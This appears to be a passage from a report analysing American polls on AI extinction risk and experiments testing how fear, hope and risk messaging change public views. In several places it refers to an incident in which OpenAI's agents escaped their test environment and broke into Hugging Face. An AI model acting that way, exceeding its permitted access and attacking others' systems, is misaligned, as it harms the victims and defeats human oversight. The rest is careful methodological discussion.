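CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

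*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of adults were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Fourteen per cent were not so concerned and 11 per cent were not concerned at all. Twenty-four per cent had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

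Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose AI agents doing so by themselves. Some of the 73 per cent may therefore have been thinking of a terrorist with an AI system or a war fought with one. Their concern does not necessarily mean that they agree with Yudkowsky, whose argument is about a machine that nobody controls.

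Ipsos then interviewed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the *Washington Post* from 9 to 13 October. It used a probability-based panel, whose members are chosen at random and invited to join. According to ABC News, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good. People were more evenly divided about its effect on themselves, with 50 per cent calling it good and 49 per cent bad. Thirty-three per cent saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. Many more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent), eliminating many jobs (65), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62) or increasing economic inequality (54).

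In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 per cent of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver in the article mentioned *The Terminator*, but he mainly feared that self-driving trucks would take his job.

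### Why 73 per cent and 33 per cent can both be right

Arranged by date, the published figures give a very strange history of American opinion. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports that in an earlier YouGov poll for Yahoo, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

| Poll | Interviews | People asked | What they judged | Answers counted | Share |
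|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | Likely | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
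| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Somewhat or very concerned | 73% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | The risk of extinction from the growth of AI | High | 33% |

If these figures showed a trend, fear would have halved over the winter, more than doubled during the summer, and halved again in October. The last drop looks the most sudden, because Ipsos began its interviews nine days after Quinnipiac published its results. Sampling error cannot explain a gap of 40 points, since Ipsos reports a margin of error of 2 points for the whole sample and 2.8 for questions it asked only half of the sample.

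The wording of the questions explains more of the difference between the two results. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about something that could happen, whereas Ipsos asked how great the risk was. People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, as homeowners are when they insure against fire. The questions were also about different outcomes, because humanity could survive a threat to its survival.

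The two headline figures also depend on which answers each organisation counted. Quinnipiac combined the top two of its four answers. Only 38 per cent were very concerned, five points above ABC's 33 per cent. ABC's figure excludes everyone who rated the risk below high. The Czech news site iDNES.cz, in *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, describes the answers about job losses as "high or very high", so ABC's figure for extinction may also combine two answers.

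Many people outside ABC's 33 per cent probably saw some risk of extinction. The poll's questions about benefits allowed a middle answer. When Ipsos asked whether AI would make people more productive, 20 per cent saw a big chance and 38 per cent saw little or no chance, which leaves about 42 per cent in between. If people used the scale for extinction similarly, much of the remaining 67 per cent thought extinction was possible but not a high risk.

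Both results could be correct. Suppose the same 100 people answer both polls. Thirty-three think the risk of extinction is high and are concerned about it. Another 40 think the risk is moderate or low but are still concerned, because everyone would die. The other 27 are not concerned or have no opinion. Quinnipiac would report that 73 per cent are concerned, and ABC would report that 33 per cent think the risk is high.

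Even within a single question, Politico's poll gives very different results depending on which answers are counted. In the poll, 17 per cent of Americans think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity. Adding those who see a significant risk brings the total to 37 per cent, and adding those who see a moderate risk brings it to 63 per cent. All three figures are accurate, but readers learn little from a headline with only one of them unless they know which answers it includes.

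Other differences between the polls may have affected their results, but nobody has measured whether they did. Ipsos asked about extinction as one of several risks, and it may have seemed remote next to hacking and job losses. People may also answer an interviewer differently from an online questionnaire, as Ipsos (2026) warns when comparing its online results with older telephone surveys.

The Yahoo poll also shows that many people have no settled forecast about AI, which is a reason not to take any of these answers too literally. Sixty-one per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, yet 63 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. Since the two figures add up to 124 per cent, at least 24 per cent must have called both outcomes likely. They may have taken "somewhat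 likely" to mean that something could happen, or judged each statement without comparing it with the other.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Two polls asked whether companies should pause AI development. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring great benefits. CNBC polled 1,000 registered voters from 14 to 18 October about a pause until Congress adopted safety rules. According to UA.News, 52 per cent wanted the pause and 32 per cent preferred to continue so as not to fall behind China. The two polls had similar results, although CNBC's question mentioned competition with China and Politico's mentioned the benefits of AI.

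Support for stopping was lower when people could choose something milder. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave them four options. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Together they make up 77 per cent, more than supported a pause in either of the other polls. When people must choose between a pause and carrying on, many who would prefer a slower pace probably choose the pause. A campaigner who quotes the Politico or CNBC result as support for a complete halt is probably counting some of these people.

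None of these questions describes the decades-long worldwide ban that MIRI wants. A voter who supports a pause until Congress passes a law may well oppose such a ban, particularly if she expects Congress to act soon.

Support for rules was broader than support for stopping. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 per cent thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to set guardrails for AI. That question is vague and mentions no drawback, but 86 per cent also supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The second result is better evidence because respondents had to accept a drawback to agree. Supporting standards still leaves open what they should require, which was the difficulty SIAI raised with Hibbard in 2003.

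### Party and age

In YouGov's 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 78 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats said that AI could eventually threaten the human race. By autumn 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans. In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 per cent of Donald Trump's voters. In ABC's poll, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34 per cent of independents and 24 per cent of Republicans. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and some of his supporters may have followed him. But the polls also used different questions. In 2023 YouGov asked only whether a threat was possible, which might have hidden a difference between the parties in how large people thought the threat was.

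The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the Politico answers by 2024 vote. Equal shares of Harris and Trump voters, 17 per cent, thought destruction almost certain. The two groups differed most on the next answer, a significant risk, which 26 per cent of Harris voters and 17 per cent of Trump voters chose. Among Trump voters, 44 per cent favoured a pause and 40 per cent favoured continuing.

Republicans also disagree with one another. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a fuller reprint of ABC's report, reports that 80 per cent of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI. Among other Republicans, 49 per cent approved and 50 per cent disapproved. Fifty-four per cent of all Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

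The University of Wisconsin–Madison concluded from its October 2025 survey that AI was not a polarised issue, but that now looks less secure. In April 2026 about equal shares of Americans trusted each party more on AI, and by October Democrats led by 26 per cent to 19. Still, about half trusted neither party in both months.

Younger adults were more negative than older ones. In ABC's poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, as did 59 per cent of those in their thirties and 53 per cent of people aged 40 and over. In the Associated Press poll, people under 30 were also more concerned about AI than those over 60. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that Generation Z, its youngest group, was the most pessimistic about jobs. The questions were about AI in general, its speed or its effect on work, so the answers do not show that young people are the most afraid of extinction.

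### What changed, and when

The University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed Americans about AI in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and again in October 2025. The results were broadly similar, and Americans saw both risks and benefits each time. The surveys therefore show no lasting shift from contentment to fear after chatbots arrived, although concern could have risen and fallen between them.

Trippenbach and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about the period up to autumn 2025. In various polls, around 60 per cent of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI, with no clear rise. Some surveys suggested that worry about AI's harms was falling, while others suggested that fear of particular harms, such as job losses and deepfakes, was growing. More than two years after the 2023 letter and statement, they found no strong evidence that worry about existential risk had become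 more common.

Quinnipiac's repeated questions show a clearer change after April 2025. The figures below come from its September 2026 release, from HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, and from Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026).

| Quinnipiac question | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
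|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% | – |
| AI will make the respondent's own job obsolete | 21% | 30% | – |
| The respondent has used AI for research | 37% | More than half | – |

The first release, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reported that Americans had mixed feelings about AI's effect on society. Eleven months later, they were using AI more but viewed it less favorably. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good had risen by 11 points, which is too much to be sampling error in polls of this size (the March poll had 1,397 respondents).

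Several developments in those eleven months could have made people more negative. Adam Raine's suicide became news in August 2025, MIRI's book came out in September, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October. More people used AI at work and at home, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) notes that four technology companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year. Fear of losing jobs is a strong candidate, because expectations of job losses rose by 14 points. The book is a weaker one, because Quinnipiac asked about harm in people's day-to-day lives and the book is about everyone dying. But no poll in the series falls between the news of Raine's suicide and the book's publication, so the figures cannot rule out an effect from the book.

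The share of Americans who expected AI to do harm in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September 2026, going from 55 per cent to 53, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and the heads of the leading companies had called for a slower pace. These events may have made people more afraid for the survival of humanity, which this question did not measure. Politico and ABC asked about extinction but gave no earlier results for the same question, so their autumn figures cannot show whether that fear had grown.

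Even a rise in those figures would not show what caused it. The events of summer and autumn came close together, and some led to others. The Blaze reports that Amodei wrote his essay after current and former employees of his company had warned that AI could kill everyone. By the time Public First ran its poll, a respondent might have heard about the agents, the employees and the essay in one news bulletin. Pollsters also tend to ask about a subject when it is in the news, so their results may measure concern at its peak.

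The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a starting point for a better comparison. It reports how about 1,300 adults answered a set of questions in February and March, and how a similar number answered them from 16 June to 19 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so most of the summer interviews probably took place before the public knew of it. Asking the same questions again would show whether opinion changed afterwards. A repeat poll could not separate the effect of the attack from that of the executives' warnings, because nearly everyone who heard about one had the chance to hear about the other.

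## Experiments that test messages

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of other news at the time. Researchers have run several on AI since ChatGPT appeared. One set tests a complaint advocates have heard since 2023, that talk of extinction makes people forget the harm AI is already doing.

### The charge of distraction

A few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and discuss "actual risks" instead. They also thought the picture of an all-powerful machine suited technology companies, because it encourages investment and weakens the arguments for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes their editorial and replies to it in *Big bang, low bar*.

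Price replies that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments already follow this rule. They examine many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is could kill him. Wrongly dismissing the danger from AI could kill eight billion people, so Price puts a much heavier burden of proof on people who dismiss it than on those who raise it.

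Price used spaceflight and aviation to suggest how certain people should be before they set aside a risk to the whole species. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure on the space shuttle, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the real figure at about 1 in 100 launches. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, which Price offered as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. To set the risk aside, the editors of *Nature* would have needed to be almost certain that Stuart Russell and other leading scientists were wrong, and Price did not believe they had the expertise for that.

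The reasoning resembles the Pascal's Mugging that troubled Karnofsky, since a large enough disaster could seem to justify almost any precaution. Price answers that the objection applies to tiny probabilities, and that people's estimates of the chance of an AI disaster are much higher.

Price's argument is a good reason to study the danger, but it does not weaken the editors' claim about attention. He sees no reason why people should not care about both kinds of risk, and he notes that regulators have to deal with both. He also grants that time and money are limited. Researchers can test whether readers' concern is limited in the same way.

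### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the claim in its title on 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They found all the participants through the online panel Prolific, and nobody took part twice.

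Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short introductory text. One group read about AI's existential threats, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in subject.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. The figure in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if none of the predicted effects existed, about three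 or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
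| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest stayed where they were. That is a modest change, though the readers had seen only five headlines. The rise also doesn't necessarily mean that readers thought a catastrophe was more likely. The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so someone could give a higher rating because they now thought AI could kill everyone, without thinking that it would. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first study, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

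Study 2 provides the best evidence for the claim by *Nature*'s editors that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the result narrowly missed the 5 per cent significance threshold after the correction. If anything, they also thought those harms more likely. The larger Study 3 found neither effect. In Study 1, contrary to the editors' claim, the extinction headlines made AI look more capable of immediate harm.

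Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. This conclusion is fair, but weaker than the title of their paper. They also found that people in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, which is some reassurance for anyone who fears that the public has forgotten about biased software and lost jobs.

The editors could still be right about institutions. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a newspaper has only one front page, and a minister who spends the autumn on a summit about catastrophic risk has less time for a bill on discrimination. An experiment on individuals cannot detect that competition. It tests the editors' claim only for what readers believe a few minutes after reading.

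### Human-like wording and a packet about danger

Some critics object more to the language people use about AI than to the subject of the warnings. If a journalist writes that a model "thinks" or "decides", readers may believe that it has a mind, and fear it or trust it too much. In 2001, Yudkowsky objected to such habits for a different reason, blaming them for the idea that machines would rebel.

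In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific and gave most of them a packet of seven or eight pages, taken from published articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Each packet had two versions with the same content but different wording. Some participants read that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and took a short comprehension test on each article. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who scored below seven out of nine, which left 815 of the 900 responses.

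They compared the two versions on 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether people might lose control of it. They judged the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the data are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. A Bayes factor can also favour no effect. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 outcomes and was unclear on whether AI would equal human teachers.

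People encounter such wording every day, and a single reading is only a small part of that exposure, so the wording may still matter over time. It may also affect other beliefs. In a German experiment with 862 people, *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* found that an article in machine-like wording increased readers' trust in AI. Still, on these 13 outcomes, advocates probably lose little by writing "the model wants" in a short article.

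A separate group of 100 of the 900 participants, 97 of whom passed the reading test, got a packet that Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards these readers had a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and were less confident that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor of 36.87). Their views on whether users or developers were to blame for harm, and on whether AI would replace human workers, probably changed little.

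The result was inconclusive on loss of control, the subject closest to the advocates' argument. The study had only 97 readers, so it could have missed a change in their views caused by the packet.

The other two results are less secure than the Bayes factors suggest, because Hou and colleagues judged the packet only by comparing its readers' answers before and after. They had included it just to check that one sitting could change anyone's answers at all. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, and a large shift within an hour is hard to explain except by the reading. But for safety testing they used different questions before and after, in the same order for everyone. If the second set happened to describe harms that are harder to prevent, confidence would have fallen even among people who had read something unrelated. Four other groups answered the same two sets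 of questions before and after reading neutral packets, so subtracting the change in those groups would have removed the problem.

Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. After the Doomsday packet, people described the chatbot in more human terms. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they give (2.671) is smaller than another they call weak, so one of the figures or descriptions may be a mistake.

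Comparing people's views before and after they see a message is still better than asking them whether their views have changed. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards 79 per cent said they were more concerned, including 21 per cent who were much more concerned, and 80 per cent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. The participants knew what the material was meant to do, so some may have said it worked out of politeness.

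### Articles about benefits and articles about risks

Hou and colleagues chose frightening material for their extra packet partly because an experiment published in 2025 in the journal *Science Communication* had shown that a news article could change opinions of AI. It took place in May 2024 with an online sample of Americans matched to the census on age, sex, education, region and race. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words saying that AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of life. Others read an article of similar length saying that AI would make them worse. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

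On a seven-point scale, the article about benefits made people 0.40 points more positive about AI's future effects, and the article about risks made them 0.80 points more negative. The benefits article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the risks article lowered it by 0.67. The risks article therefore shifted opinion two to three times as much as the benefits article did.

The article about risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article about benefits did not reduce it. The editors of *Nature* had feared the opposite effect, that alarming stories would weaken the case for regulating the industry. But they were complaining about stories of an all-powerful machine, whereas this article was about errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots. The risk article also lowered readers' faith in science generally by 0.22 points, which could be a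 problem for a campaign that relies on scientists.

These articles would probably have smaller effects in ordinary life. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and people often spend less time than that on a story. The rule may also have distorted the comparison, because it could not apply to the control group, who had no article to read. The final groups contained 829 people who read about benefits, 877 who read about risks and 1,330 in the control group. If the three groups started out equal in size, a third or more of the people given an article were missing from the final groups, and those who remained may have been more interested in AI or easier to persuade.

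An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found much smaller effects with much shorter messages. Participants read a single sentence, either about AI solving the world's problems or about its dangers, including that it "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59 per cent after the hopeful sentence, 55 per cent after the frightening one and 58 per cent with no sentence. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. A longer explanation seems to change opinions more than a single sentence, but the experiments were several years apart, and the public heard a great deal about AI in between.

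SIAI's early material described the promise and the danger together, but neither of these experiments showed any participant both. Describing the benefits might make the warning more credible, by showing that the speaker isn't against technology, or it might offset the warning's effect. An experiment with a fourth group that read both articles could have measured this.

### Fear and hope

Johanna Roniger tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI risk in a master's dissertation at Oxford, which she summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article concentrated on promising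 efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. "Hope" here means hope of avoiding disaster, not hope for the cures and riches that Kurzweil or SIAI promised.

The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Of those who read the fear article, 9 per cent rated existential risk at 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1, "extremely low". This is evidence against the idea, which terror management theory might suggest, that thoughts of death simply make people dismiss the subject. However, readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which limited its effect.

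The tone mattered less for views on regulation. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. In an automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Roniger posted the results, this became a finding that a hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation. Roniger's explanation for the hope article's higher score is that it made regulation seem more likely to work, so people saw more point in supporting it.

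The fear article won the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. People who felt more hopeful were less likely to want one. People who read either the fear article or the hope article also said they were more likely to read about the risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months, though these effects were small and nobody checked whether people actually did either.

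Roniger used only one article for each emotion, which limits all these results. As a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out, any other difference between the articles could explain why one worked better. The fear article, for example, might have described more clearly how things go wrong. Roniger tried to get round this by asking readers what they had felt, but she had randomly assigned only the articles, so readers' feelings could also depend on their existing views. Someone who already thought AI was dangerous would be more frightened by any of the articles and also more likely to want a pause.

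Roniger also wrote that she had tested too many things without solid hypotheses, and she found it hard to draw firm recommendations from the study alone. Her main advice was that communicators should know what they want to achieve. Based on her figures, someone who wants a pause might choose the fear article, while someone who wants a regulator could choose any of the three.

### Ranking messages against one another

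Trippenbach and colleagues used a different method to compare many more messages. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random.

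This is best-worst scoring, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling. Its advantage is that people cannot call everything important, as they can when they rate messages one at a time. In the simplest version, a message's score is the number of times people chose it as the most compelling, minus the number of times they chose it as the least. Imagine that 100 people answer one question with these four messages:

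| Invented message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may take your job | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| AI may harm your child | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| AI may help terrorists build weapons | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| AI may end humanity | 10 | 45 | −35 |

The scores always add up to zero because every answer gives one message a point and takes a point from another. A message can therefore score above zero only if at least one other scores below zero.

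In the real test, messages about jobs did best and those about children came second. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score.

In Trippenbach and colleagues' detailed results, existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although their summary says it did worst in every group. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, while messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

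Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme scored about zero. One clumsy sentence could have lowered the average for extinction in a similar way, and three sentences cannot represent Yudkowsky and Soares's book-length argument. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages.

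The middling result for weapons doesn't fit well with their explanation that extinction did badly because people avoid reminders of death. Weapons of mass destruction are an obvious reminder of death too. Perhaps extinction did badly because it seems unfamiliar or unlikely, and people find it easier to imagine a terrorist using a bomb than a machine carrying out a plan.

Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala of the Seismic Foundation ran the test with co-authors from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The result supports the foundation's existing preference for campaigning on everyday concerns. The method is standard and these affiliations don't make the numbers wrong, but the same people chose the themes, wrote the messages and drew the conclusions. A test by MIRI, using its own best sentences about extinction, would be an interesting check.

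### Why the lowest-ranked message can still work

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from a test they call "experimental validation" that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Hoes and Gilardi, however, found that headlines about extinction changed people's beliefs, and Roniger found that a frightening article increased support for a pause. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

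Best-worst scoring shows which message people prefer, but it has no control group, so it cannot show what any message achieves compared with no message. Suppose researchers gave each of the four invented messages to a separate group chosen at random, and gave a fifth group nothing to read. In the fifth group, 10 per cent sign a petition, compared with 16 per cent in the group that read about jobs, 15 for children, 13 for weapons and 12 for extinction. Extinction is still last, but it has persuaded people to sign. If every group had stayed at 10 per cent, none of the messages would have worked, but best-worst scoring would still have ranked one of them first.

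The messages people find most compelling could even differ from the ones that change the most minds. People tend to choose a message about something they already care about. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 57 per cent were already concerned about AI's effect on jobs, so they may learn nothing new from another sentence on the subject. Most people may find a message about losing control of a superintelligence the weakest of the four, yet it may change more minds because fewer of them had thought about it before. People are also poor judges of what would make them act. In the foundation's focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw a connection with politics, and many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

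People can also believe a warning and still rank it last among the messages they are shown. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a poll in which 59 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26 per cent disagreed. Many of those who agreed might still choose a message about their children over a warning about extinction if they saw both.

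The ranking is useful to campaigners because issues compete in an election. It suggests that talking about jobs and children is an easier way to get people's attention. But attention to jobs may lead only to laws about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over everyday harms will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that also help to prevent a catastrophe. They admit that this anger might produce only age limits for chatbots, which would satisfy the public without reducing the larger danger.

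### From present harms to future ones

Professional message designers have reached conclusions closer to Trippenbach's than to MIRI's. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to explain social issues, tested ways of framing AI in several stages, including a survey experiment. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the early research found the public did not understand well what AI is or how it works. The institute's guide for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), therefore tells them to begin with a plain explanation, distinguish AI from human thinking, and direct attention away from fear and hype.

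This seems to conflict with Roniger's finding that fear raised people's estimates of the risk. But the institute wants people to see harm from AI as a product of how society is organised, and to see regulation as legitimate. On support for regulation, Roniger's hope article did at least as well as her fear article. The advice to distinguish AI from human thinking asks writers to state the difference outright, which goes further than the change of wording that had little effect in Hou's study.

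A newer test suggests that campaigners may not have to choose between talking about everyday harms and talking about catastrophe. In July and August 2026 the polling firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a message as they heard it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all four groups. It starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then moves to the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and then to future catastrophes.

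The attack on Hugging Face gives this sequence a step between job loss and the end of the world. In 2023, advocates had no such real case of AI systems doing serious damage that nobody had asked for. But dial tests record only how people feel as they listen, and the groups were not a representative sample. To find out whether the last part of the message wins support or merely does no harm, researchers would have to play some people a version without it.

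## Before-and-after studies of audiences

The simplest way for advocates to test the effect of a talk or video is to ask the same people the same questions before and after it. A listener might put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent before a talk and 50 per cent afterwards. But these studies have no comparison group that hears a different talk or none, so researchers cannot tell how much of the rise would have happened anyway. The news hardly changes in an hour, but people may answer differently the second time because the first survey made them think, or because they know what the speaker hopes to hear.

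### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He summarised its case for about 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Soares and Kestin reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped study how far he had persuaded people.

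The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Someone who expected governments to step in could therefore give a high probability and still think such a disaster unlikely. People chose one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its band.

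About 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares matched 89 people who answered both. In this group the mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher band, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same band. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split this lopsided would happen less than once in a thousand times. The share who were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate rose from 17 to 28 per cent.

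The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Heard about AI risk before | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining person, who had heard nothing at all, moved up.

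The pattern makes sense, since newcomers had the most to learn. But Kestin and Soares didn't ask people how much they had already heard until the second survey. A listener surprised by what she had just heard might have decided that she had known only a little beforehand, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are. None of the self-described experts moved up, and only two moved at all. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

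### How much of the room moved

The 29 people who moved up are 33 per cent of the 89. Nobody knows whether the other 91 or so people in the room changed their minds. If none of them moved up, the share for the whole room was 16 per cent (29 of 180). The true share is probably higher than that, but it could well be below 33 per cent, since people who found the talk unconvincing may have been less willing to fill in a second survey. If the others' views did not change, the mean rise for the whole room was 3.2 points instead of 6.4.

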